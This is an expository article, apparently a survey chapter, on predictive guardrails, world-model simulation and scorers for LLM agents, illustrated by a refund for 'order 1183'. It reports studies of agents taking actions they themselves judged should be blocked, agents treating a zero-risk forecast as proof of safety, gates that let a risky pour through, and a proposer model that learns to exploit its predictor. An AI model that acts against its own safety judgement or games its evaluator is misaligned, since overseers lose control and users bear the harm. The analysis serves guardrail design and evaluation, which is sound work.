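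The replay was a harsh test, because the agent followed a fixed list of orders and couldn't react when the real board differed from the predicted one. An agent that executes one action, observes the result and plans again, as WebDreamer does, should be affected less by wrong predictions. The result is more worrying for agents that simulate a whole plan and then execute it, as in the experiments with MCP-Cosmos.

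When the models also received the opponents' orders at each step, plans from the trained ones succeeded about 56% of the time in simulation and 51% in the real game, an overestimate of only about five percentage points. Both figures are below 65.0%, so mistakes about the rules also lowered the success rate somewhat.

Another experiment is closer to how a search compares candidates. The researchers replaced the agent's orders with alternatives and asked the model to predict the board for each version. In cases where the change made no difference to the real outcome, the trained Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time when given only the agent's orders, and 29.4% of the time when given everyone's orders.

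The model has to predict the opponents' orders, and it may predict different orders for each candidate action. A search comparing two actions would then partly measure differences in the predicted orders. A program could reduce this problem by generating several possible sets of orders and testing every candidate against the same sets. Ni and colleagues likewise recommend planning for a range of possible responses instead of a single prediction.

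Diplomacy is an unusually hard case because the other players are rivals who choose their moves in secret. Most of a shop's customers aren't trying to defeat its support agent, but like a Diplomacy player, the agent has to act before it knows what the others will do, whether that's the packing team, the bank or the customer.

### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

A forecast that is often wrong might still make an agent safer if it catches some of the worst actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this with four agent models, one each from the Qwen, Gemini, GLM and GPT families. By default, the same model acted and made the forecasts, using SafePred's method of describing the next result and possible later risks in words.

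The agents worked in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows, such as filing a report or handling a complaint, with rules about which tools and records an agent may use and what it may disclose. IS-Bench contains household tasks with hazards, such as pouring water next to a power strip. Each agent worked in three ways:

- **No forecast.** The agent acts on its own reasoning.
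- **Optional advice.** The agent can request a forecast for a candidate action and is free to ignore it.
- **Gate.** A program obtains a forecast for each action that needs checking. If the predicted risk is too high, it blocks the action and asks the agent for another, which it also checks.

The table shows the results on the digital workflows. Each cell gives the safety score, then the task completion score, both out of 100.

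| Agent | No forecast | Optional advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 83.63 | 73.40 / 84.42 | 85.10 / 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 88.07 | 70.12 / 88.21 | 72.20 / 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 85.69 | 62.54 / 84.22 | 74.50 / 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 89.81 | 75.12 / 83.31 | 78.29 / 85.15 |

The safety score deducts points for breaking the rules on tools, records and information, so a score of 85 doesn't mean 85% of the runs were safe.

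The gate raised the safety score of all four agents, which is evidence for predictive guardrails. Gemini's task completion score did not fall, but Qwen's fell by about one point, Terra's by almost five and GLM's by more than eight.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Zhao and colleagues report three safety scores for Qwen without forecasts, one for each forecaster they paired it with. These scores range from 76.81 to 78.79, although none of them involved a forecaster. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points from the gate is only slightly larger than this 1.98-point range, while the other three agents' gains are clearly larger.

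The gate raised Qwen's safety score more with Qwen's own forecasts (8.3 points) than with forecasts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash (3.7) or Gemini (2.7). Optional advice lowered the score with all three forecasters, by between 3.4 and 5.9 points, so this drop is probably real, at least for Qwen.

The results on the household tasks were less favourable. The best measure for these tasks is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks. The gate raised this share from 20.38% to 32.98% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28.29% to 21.15% for GLM and changed it little for the other two models.

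With optional advice, GPT-5.6-Terra's share of safe successes on the household tasks fell from 27.50% to 22.00%, even though it never requested a forecast. The drop must therefore come from chance or from the mere presence of an extra tool. Gemini's gain is more than twice as large as this drop, but GLM's loss is only slightly larger and could be chance.

The gate also increased token use. On the digital workflows, the average task used about 850,000 tokens with the gate and 135,000 without forecasts, or 6.3 times as many. On the household tasks, the gate used about 3.2 times as many. A developer could avoid much of this increase by checking only irreversible actions, but the gate would then miss earlier steps that make later harm possible.

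### How high accuracy can hide missed risks

To find out how good the forecasts were, Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict risks in recorded runs. They measured both accuracy and recall, which is the share of truly risky actions that the forecaster flags:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{N}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of risky actions flagged, $FN$ the number of risky actions missed, $TN$ the number of safe actions passed, and $N$ the total.

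Most actions are safe, so a forecaster can be accurate without being useful. Suppose 30 of 1,000 actions are risky. A forecaster that never warns is 97% accurate but misses every risk. A second forecaster flags 24 of the 30 risky actions (80% recall) but also 100 safe ones, so it is only 89.4% accurate. If a missed risk does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, the second forecaster's errors do about a fifth as much harm as the first's.

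In the experiments, some forecasting models with relatively high accuracy missed many risky actions, and some with lower accuracy had steadier recall. The models also often failed to identify which rule an action would break, which an agent needs to know to choose a safer action.

Recall often fell when the models had to look more than one action ahead, even where accuracy stayed about the same. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agent environments, had fairly stable recall when it predicted later risks directly. Predicting every intermediate step didn't reliably help. At the sixth action on the digital workflows, Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules had higher accuracy but lower recall using this method than using direct prediction.

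Forecasting is difficult partly because the results depend on what the agent does next. For example, an agent might inspect an internal report, draft a public summary, and then publish a version that contains people's names. A forecaster that looks three actions ahead must predict the publication from the inspection alone. If the agent could just as well have removed the names, even a perfect model of the software couldn't predict which it would do. A check immediately before publication avoids this problem because the draft already exists. A developer who can run only a few forecasts should therefore run them just before irreversible actions.

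### What happens when the forecasts are deliberately wrong

A safety gain with the gate doesn't prove that the forecasts are good, because being interrupted might change an agent's behaviour by itself. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering what the forecaster told the gate and the agent. The results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital workflows were:

| Forecast | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
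| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal, with gate | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement and advice inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Replaced by a test in a sandbox copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

A control condition gave the agent unrelated statements, such as "This workspace contains several folders and documents", instead of explanations of why its action was risky. Safety didn't fall, but the agent completed much less of its work, presumably because it no longer knew what to change.

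Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent doesn't faithfully use the content of forecasts. That conclusion seems too strong, because they replaced the explanation but kept the judgement of whether the action was risky. The gate could therefore still block dangerous actions. The control shows that the agent didn't need the explanation to be safer, but not that the gate would work without a valid judgement.

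Compared with normal forecasts, unrelated text raised GLM's and Qwen's safety scores but lowered Gemini's. All three models completed less of their work.

When the forecasts were inverted, the gate blocked actions that the forecaster had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky. The safety score still rose to 90.1 because most actions are routine, and with those blocked, the agent did almost nothing and so broke few rules. Gemini reached a perfect safety score of 100 in this test but scored 4.7 for task completion.

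A safety score alone therefore doesn't show whether a guardrail predicts harm or just prevents work. With normal forecasts, GLM gained ten points in safety but lost eight in completion, so some of its gain may also come from doing less. That is less likely for Qwen, which completed almost as much work with the gate as without it. The controls didn't include a gate that blocked the same share of actions at random, which would have helped separate the two effects.

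**Sandbox results.** In the last control, a program ran each candidate action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules, so the agent received the action's actual consequences in the copy instead of a prediction. Qwen's and GLM's safety scores were almost the same as with normal forecasts (GLM scored 73.8, compared with 74.5). For these two agents, prediction errors were probably not the main cause of the remaining violations.

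A sandbox test covers one action at a time and can detect only the problems its safety checks are written to detect. Every step of the leak in DreamGuard's example could therefore pass, because no single step exposes the confidential file. The refund for order 1183 would also pass unless the checks compared the delivery addresses.

Gemini's result was much better. Its safety score was 82.4 with sandbox tests, 72.2 with forecasts and 69.5 with neither, and it also completed slightly more of its work with the tests. Running the action on a copy was clearly better for Gemini than predicting its result, although Zhao and colleagues emphasise the violations that remained.

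### An exact simulator that most agents used badly

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) eliminated prediction errors by letting agents try each action in an exact clone of the environment before taking it. They tested nine GPT, Llama and Qwen models that can read images on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. If inaccurate predictions were the only obstacle, the clone should have helped.

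Most of the models, except the GPT-5 family, did slightly worse on average with access to the clone. Giving the models a video generator to help them answer questions about images made almost no difference.

The published procedure may put simulation at a disadvantage because it counts simulated and real actions towards the same limit. An agent that tries an action in the clone first has fewer steps left for the task. This could explain some of the losses, but not why some models hardly used the clone.

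An agent can fail to benefit from a good simulator because it doesn't consult the simulator, misreads the result, or understands the result but doesn't act on it.

Agents often don't consult a simulator even when they can. Qian and colleagues found that some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and that larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones. Zhao and colleagues also found low use in newer models. When forecasts were optional, their agents requested one in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows but only 0% to 16% of the household tasks.

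It is sometimes reasonable for an agent not to ask for a forecast. In the household tests, one agent had no forecast but still switched off an electric fan before cleaning it. The danger is that an agent will skip the simulation when an action looks routine, as the refund for order 1183 does. A gate solves this because the program requests the forecast whether or not the agent sees a reason to.

Qian and colleagues found that agents misused about 15% of the simulated results. Some agents simulated only one course of action, so they had nothing to compare it with, and others trusted their own reasoning over the simulation. Agents can also describe an action badly when they request a simulation, and then the result may be accurate for that description but not for the action they intend to take.

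Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that was about to submit a compliance report. It identified the filing as irreversible and requested a forecast. The forecaster reported zero risk, which the agent treated as proof that it was safe to submit, but the benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. A forecaster can report zero risk because it lacks the relevant information.

This may help explain why optional advice made Qwen less safe, since a reassuring forecast could stop an agent from checking further. On the digital workflows, agents changed their next action after 88% to 95% of the consultations that the researchers could trace, but the recorded rate at which they corrected an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0% and 20%.

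**Failure to act.** Another agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off, so it proposed pouring the water again. The forecaster identified the strip as still live, but this time rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

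The first forecast was correct, and the agent understood it. The warning failed because the gate evaluated the second attempt without considering the first. A safer gate would record why it blocked an action and keep blocking it until that reason no longer applied. For order 1183, it could block the refund until the agent had compared both delivery addresses, even if a later forecast showed a low risk.

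### Safety judgements that fail to govern action

Agents may also fail to act on their own correct judgement. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2, tool-use scenarios in which a possible action broke a stated rule, for example because the agent lacked approval. They asked each model whether to allow or block the action. Separately, they presented the same scenario as a choice between tool calls and measured the model's preference for the forbidden call, $a_t$, as

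$$m = \ell(a_t) - \log \sum_{a \neq a_t} e^{\ell(a)},$$

where $\ell$ is the log probability that the model assigns to a call, adjusted for the call's length. A higher $m$ means a stronger preference for the forbidden call.

In 16 of the 60 test scenarios, Qwen correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it. Mistral did so in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

These figures describe preferences among written options. No model executed anything, so the figures don't measure how often agents carry out actions they consider unsafe. Gemma was inconsistent in every case, which also suggests that the measure may partly reflect how the test presents and scores the calls.

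Chen and colleagues' more informative experiments examined the models' internal activity. In each model, they found directions that pushed its judgement towards "block", and others that pushed its preference away from the forbidden call. At equal strength, the first set shifted preferences only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as the second. The models still represented information about safety when they chose an action, but the directions that controlled their judgement had little influence on the choice.

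The researchers then put the judgement and the choice into one continuous text. Strengthening the judgement internally still had no more effect on the later choice than a random disturbance of the same size. But when they wrote the word "BLOCK" into the prompt themselves, the models' preferences shifted strongly.

A developer therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will avoid an action just because it can explain why the action is wrong. Including that judgement in the agent's prompt should help, but a gate is safer because it blocks the call even if the agent tries to make it.

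### What a better world model is worth

Another way to use predictions is to train the agent to make them, in the hope that this teaches it to act well. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether the predictions have to be correct. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. They rewarded one copy for predicting the true next observation and one for predicting an observation from an unrelated step, and gave another rewards at random.

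| Training | Predictions judged correct | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% |
| Unrelated observations | 27.25% | 34.55% |
| Random rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% |

The copy trained on unrelated observations predicted worse than the untrained model but solved three times as many tasks. All the trained copies repeated themselves less and more often considered several actions before choosing one. Most of the improvement apparently came from these changes in behavior rather than from learning how the environment works.

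These figures come from a test in which the agent could choose from a list of valid actions. Without the list, agents trained on true observations solved 8.95% of tasks, fewer than those trained with unrelated observations (14.52%) or random rewards (14.34%).

Che and colleagues measured task success, not safety, in a small model from 2024. They also studied training, whereas a search uses a world model each time it chooses an action. Their result is therefore no reason to drop simulation from a search, where simulation raised task success for WebDreamer and R-WoM. But if an agent succeeds more often after being trained on predictions, that doesn't prove it predicts well.

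Accurate simulation clearly helped in one experiment by Ni and colleagues. At each move, the agent proposed up to ten sets of orders and chose the one with the best predicted board. When a well-trained world model also received the opponents' orders, the agent gained almost as many supply centres as with the real rules engine. Without the opponents' orders, the same model gave it almost no advantage, and the agent overrated the orders it chose.

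Simulated experience can also replace some real experience in training. Ni and colleagues trained small models to imitate successful play and tested them from 200 starting positions. A model trained on 1,000 real games succeeded 47.5% of the time. Adding 1,000 games simulated by a world model raised this to 53.5%, about the same as adding 1,000 more real games (54.0%). Training on 2,000 simulated games alone gave only 47.5%.

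The world model behind the imagined games was trained on records of games that people had played. A shop could similarly train a world model on its past refunds, without issuing new ones for practice. But employees had a reason to approve most of those refunds, so the records would contain few examples of the mistakes the model most needs to predict.

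## Can a model's own judgement replace an observed outcome?

If an agent only simulates the refund for order 1183, no bank or customer responds, so nothing outside the agent can show that the simulation was wrong. The agent has to rely on ratings of its own predictions. Researchers call these ratings feedback, but they also use the word for test results and human corrections, which can carry much more information.

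### Three kinds of feedback

Self-feedback is a model's evaluation of its own proposals or predictions without new outside information. In the duplicate-order case, the model that proposed the refund might reread the complaint and conclude that the refund looks right. A second model might judge the refund from the same complaint. The agent might instead call `get_order`, run a test or ask the customer, and get evidence that neither model had.

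*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts a second model's opinion as external feedback, alongside tools and people. For irreversible actions, that opinion seems closer to self-feedback, because a second model that reads the same text has no more information about this shop's records than the first.

### What a second look can and cannot find

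Let $s$ be the state of the shop, $o$ what the agent has observed, and $z$ anything a model writes after reading $o$, such as a critique or a rating. The model produces $z$ from $o$, its training and chance. The unread records have no influence on $z$ except through $o$, so

$$P(s \mid o,z) = P(s \mid o).$$

If one in ten double-charge complaints involves a gift, as in the earlier example, the chance that order 1183 is a gift is still 10% after twenty critiques. If the agent calls `get_order` and receives the record $y$, the chance becomes

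$$P(s \mid o,y) = \frac{P(y \mid s,o)\,P(s \mid o)}{P(y \mid o)},$$

which is close to 100% if the record shows a second address and close to zero if it doesn't. A second model may know better how common gifts are, but it can't tell whether this order is one.

The best reply is that the first equation describes an ideal reasoner, who has already drawn every conclusion that $o$ supports. A language model hasn't drawn them all and may overlook a fact in its context, and a second pass gives it more computation to find that fact. Checking an answer can also be easier than proposing one. Finding values that make a long logical formula true may require trying a huge number of combinations, but a model can check one combination by going through the formula once.

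This reply holds where the text the model has already read, together with what it learned in training, settles the question.

| Question about the refund | Can a second look at the same text answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the call name the order the customer complained about? | Yes |
| Does the refund policy in the prompt allow this amount? | Yes |
| Do the two records the agent has opened show different addresses? | Yes |
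| Does the unopened record contain another address? | No |
| Will the bank accept the refund? | No |

A second look is therefore worth more after `get_order` than before it.

### Self-correction, then and now

Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers and then answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options on that test often sound relevant, and being asked for a review may push a model to switch to one of them.

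Earlier papers reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of them to experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When they also used the correct answers this way, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%, but that gain came from outside evidence. Other gains came from starting with a poor prompt. On a writing task with constraints, a better first prompt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

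Those models are now three years old, and newer results partly reverse the finding. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On logical formulas, a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average across the models, and raised Haiku's success from 75.6% to 93.6%. It made a correct solution wrong in at most 2.1% of problems. So current models can correct themselves without outside evidence, at least when they can check an answer against explicit conditions.

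The gains were smaller elsewhere. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, only two of the five models improved by more than chance could explain. In Codenames, a word game with no single right answer, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. Stav and colleagues also had language models rate how checkable each part of a reasoning benchmark was, and scores tended to improve more on the parts rated more checkable.

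They did not test whether using the same amount of computation another way, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote, would have helped as much. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a simple vote. With nine responses each, the debate reached 83.0% and the vote reached 88.2%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, covers 29 open models, many of them older or smaller than the ones Stav and colleagues used. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. If $A$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

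$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH.$$

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and also corrects 35% of its wrong answers would become less accurate if it changed more than about 1.8% of its right answers to wrong ones.

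These figures give equal weight to repairing an answer and spoiling one, but for an agent the two often aren't equally important. Switching from a refund to `get_order` takes a few seconds, while the opposite switch can cost the shop money. An operator could let the model use self-feedback to cancel an irreversible action but never to introduce one, though this could prevent some work.

### A second model often makes the same mistake

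A different model would help more if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

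When models make the same mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

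In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) finds that, with many candidates, adding judges makes the accepted answers more reliable only if it raises the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones, and success barely changed.

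On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same step cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. Extra judges are therefore sometimes worth using, but an operator needs cases with known answers to find out when.

Evidence on judging agents is thinner and less encouraging. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared judges with experts on the runs of web agents. No judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least three in ten of the runs a judge marked as successful had failed. Newer judges may do better. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists further weaknesses to test for, including "argument blindness", where a judge doesn't notice a wrong value in a tool call, such as a refund whose only mistake is one wrong digit in the order number.

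### How accurate must a scorer be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024) varied a scorer's accuracy in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* Their agents wrote database queries and short programs for mathematics problems. They knew the right results, so they could build an artificial scorer that returned the true score with a chosen probability and the opposite score otherwise. They then compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the agent writes several complete programs and keeps the one with the highest score.

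When the scorer's accuracy was set to 80% or less, tree search did consistently worse than the simpler methods. At 90%, its performance rose sharply and it began to overtake them. Tree search scores unfinished work, so an early error can commit it to a bad branch and keep it from reaching the right one. Re-ranking can still choose from all the finished programs.

The real scorers mostly fell short of this. Given one right and one wrong program, GPT-4-Turbo picked the right one about 76% of the time on both sets of database queries and 93.8% of the time on mathematics. With the language-model scorers that Chen and colleagues ran in full searches, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods and performed barely better than re-ranking.

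The 90% threshold applies to those tasks and that search method. Koh and colleagues found that tree search worked clearly better than re-ranking whole trajectories on websites, probably because their scorer rated pages the agent had actually reached. A scorer of simulated refunds can rate only predicted results.

The same 200 website tasks show how much the quality of the scorer matters.

| Scorer | Success rate |
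|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of five | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of twenty | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's true reward | 43.5% |

Using one judgement added four points, and averaging twenty added 12.5, about two thirds of the gain from the true reward. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement from averaging to reduced noise. Averaging may also have helped by breaking ties, since a single judgement can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Even the true reward is an imperfect guide for search, because it rewards finished tasks but not partial progress.

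### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose a scorer's $j$-th judgement of a candidate is

$$x_j = v + b + e_j,$$

where $v$ is the candidate's true value, $b$ is an error that all judgements of this candidate share, and $e_j$ is a random error that differs each time. If these errors are independent with standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_e$, the average of $n$ judgements has an error variance of

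$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

Averaging a model's judgements reduces only the error that varies independently between them. If the error in a single judgement has a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of its variance is shared by all the judgements, averaging twenty of them lowers the standard deviation to about 0.145. No number of judgements can lower it below about 0.141.

If $b$ raised every candidate's score equally, the ranking would stay the same. But the refund for order 1183 has a large $b$ of its own, because every judgement starts from the same misleading complaint.

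### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the highest score also favours candidates whose scores are too high. Take eight candidates that are all worth 0.5, and a scorer whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.42, so the winner's expected score is

$$0.5 + 1.42 \times 0.2 \approx 0.78.$$

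The winner's true value is still 0.5, but it would appear to be worth 0.61 with two candidates and 0.87 with twenty. With eight candidates, averaging twenty judgements of each lowers the winner's apparent value to 0.56 if all the error is random, but only to 0.71 if half of the error variance is shared between judgements of the same candidate.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate still helps despite this overestimate. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner of eight scores 0.90 on average and has an average true value of 0.70, well above a random candidate's 0.50. The overestimate matters more when an operator uses the score to decide whether to act at all. If the program executes anything that scores above 0.75, then in the example with equal candidates, a single candidate passes 11% of the time, while the best of eight passes 59% of the time.

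Harmful candidates are a worse case because the loss can be far larger than the gain from a good choice. Let every decision include one action that is harmful but attractive, and let the scorer miss the harm 20% of the time. Over ten decisions, the chance of choosing harm at least once is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

This calculation assumes that every decision includes a harmful action, that the agent chooses it whenever the scorer misses the harm, and that the misses are independent. If only one decision in ten includes a harmful action, the chance of any harm falls to 18%. If the scorer misses the harm in either all ten decisions or none, the chance is 20%, but when it does miss, the agent does harm ten times. Under the original assumptions, keeping the risk below 1% would require a scorer that misses about one harmful action in a thousand.

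### Do more candidates help or hurt?

If the additional candidates are all harmless, the risk in each decision stays at 20%. But a model that proposes more actions will probably propose more harmful ones too.

Suppose each proposed action independently has a 50% chance of being right, a 12.5% chance of being harmful but attractive, and a 37.5% chance of being useless but harmless. The scorer still misses 20% of the harmful actions, and it ranks those above everything else. Below them it ranks the right actions, then the useless ones, then the harmful ones it caught. The agent always executes the top-ranked action.

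| Candidates | Chance of the right action | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 11.9% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 39.7% |

Adding a second candidate makes the right action more likely and harm less likely, because the agent now has an alternative when the scorer recognises a harmful action. Each further candidate adds another chance that the scorer will miss a harmful action and select it. The right action is most likely with five candidates, but two are better than three if the harm is more than about 6.5 times as large as the gain from the right action. With six or more candidates, the search causes harm more often than an agent that takes its first idea.

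The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but experiments on code show the same pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked whether that program was correct using a much larger set of tests. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even with free computation, and a large enough penalty reduced it to zero.

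Wrong programs became more common with more attempts because the models solved the easy problems early. The later attempts went to hard problems, where a wrong program was more likely to pass. Iyengar's formula shows that there would be a limit even without this effect. For a single problem, let $a$ be the probability that a candidate is right and the scorer accepts it, and $s$ the probability that the scorer accepts it at all. If the program picks at random among $N$ candidates' accepted answers, its chance of success is

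$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

With more candidates, the scorer is more likely to accept one, but the success rate can never exceed $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are right. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that when voting or a trained scorer picked the answer to mathematics problems, the success rate levelled off at around 100 samples, even though the chance that at least one sample was right kept rising to above 95%.

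Picking the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one replaces this limit with the share of right answers among the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower. In Iyengar's tests, choosing answers by one combined score worked better than using a judge on MATH-500 (86% to 93%, against about 81%) but worse on GPQA (about 43%, against 46% to 49%).

### Repairs that use real outcomes

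The most direct way to correct a model's judgement is to run part of the work. Chen and colleagues found that one of their scorers often ranked database queries that could not run above ones that could. They set the score of queries that could not run to zero and gave the scorer the first five rows that the other queries returned. On the harder set of queries, this raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy from 49.4% to 79.6%, and almost all of the gain came from zeroing the queries that could not run. On the easier set, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 90.0%. The queries only looked up answers, so running them did no damage. A query that deletes records would have to be tested on a copy of the database.

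A scorer can also learn from logged outcomes of past actions. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI research, where testing one idea can require training a whole model. One language model proposes changes to the way a small model learns. Another, GPT-6-sol, predicts how much each change would help, using 100 records of real experiments in its prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model on these predictions instead of on real experiments.

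Over time, the proposing model learns to make proposals that the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues measured how often the predictor ranked two tested proposals in the right order. With the original 100 records, this rate fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end, below the 50% expected by chance. In one case, the predictor forecast that a change to a model's optimiser would help, but it did harm. The share of such changes among proposals for that model family rose from 30% to 79%.

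They fix this by periodically pausing training, executing some of the proposals the predictor currently rates highest, and adding the measured results to its records. With four such updates, the predictor still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at the end. The share of the harmful optimiser change fell to 8% after the first update.

With 200 real experiments per method, updates on the top-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.06 on the study's scale, compared with 10.84 for updates on randomly chosen proposals. The selection effect concentrates the predictor's overestimates among the top-rated proposals, so testing them corrects the errors that training would otherwise exploit.

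A search doesn't retrain its model between decisions, so a shop's scorer won't necessarily deteriorate this quickly. But the search also favors actions that the scorer overrates, and the same fix should help wherever an operator can accept the consequences of executing a few of the selected actions.

### Why the repairs are hardest to get for rare, irreversible harms

Lin and colleagues lost some computing time when an experiment failed, but a shop that recalibrated a refund scorer in the same way would have to issue the mistaken refunds that its scorer rates highest.

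Logs avoid this, but if the shop blocks a suspicious refund, it never learns whether the refund would have been a mistake. Some harm also goes unrecorded. The person who should have received the gift may not know that anyone sent one, and the shop would then record the refund as a success.

Because harmful actions are rare, measuring how often a scorer misses them also takes many observed outcomes. If a scorer catches all of $n$ independent harmful actions, the operator can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about $3/n$. To show a miss rate below 1%, the operator needs about 300 harmful refunds with known outcomes. If one refund in 500 is harmful, that means examining about 150,000 refunds. Showing a miss rate below one in a thousand, the rate used in the earlier calculation, would take about 1.5 million.

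Sometimes the agent doesn't need the outcome at all. For order 1183, one call to `get_order` is better evidence than any number of judgements.

An operator can also plant known cases in a sandbox copy, such as a few hundred gifts that look like duplicate orders, and count how many refunds the scorer wrongly approves. This produces plenty of labelled mistakes without hurting a customer, but only of the kinds somebody thought to plant.

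## When should an agent look further, ask a person or act?

Before refunding order 1183, the agent can gather more evidence or ask a person to decide. The best choice depends on the forecast of harm, how serious a mistake would be, and how much time or money a check would take.

### Comparing expected losses

Suppose that 2% of the refunds an agent proposes are harmful, and that a forecast catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 proposed refunds, 20 are harmful. The forecast flags 16 of them and misses four. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless refunds and passes the other 931. After a "safe" forecast, the chance of harm is therefore

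$$p = \frac{4}{4+931} \approx 0.43\%.$$

If a refund is harmful with probability $p$ and the harm would cost $L$, acting has an expected loss of $pL$. A check that costs $C$ and always reveals the harm is worthwhile if $pL > C$. Suppose asking a person costs 5 dollars. The agent should ask if the possible loss is 10,000 dollars, because the expected loss is then 43 dollars, but it should act if the possible loss is 500 dollars, because the expected loss is then only 2.1 dollars.

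A worse forecast changes the second decision. If the forecast catches only half of the harmful refunds, ten of them pass, together with the 931 harmless ones. The chance of harm rises to 1.06% and the expected loss to 5.3 dollars, which justifies the check.

After a warning from the original forecast, the chance of harm is 16 in 65, or about 25%. Even with a possible loss of 500 dollars, the expected loss is 123 dollars, so the agent clearly should ask.

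The same rule determines when an agent should look further. If reading a record costs one cent and would reveal any harm, the agent should read it after a "safe" forecast whenever the possible loss exceeds about $2.30. An agent should therefore usually try cheap, harmless lookups before taking up a person's time.

### When the rates are unknown

The rule needs three rates, and an operator rarely knows them well. Suppose the operator tested the forecast on ten refunds known to be harmful, and it caught eight. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. For a possible loss of $500, the expected loss after a "safe" forecast is then between about $0.30 and $5.90, so the test doesn't show whether a $5 check is worthwhile.

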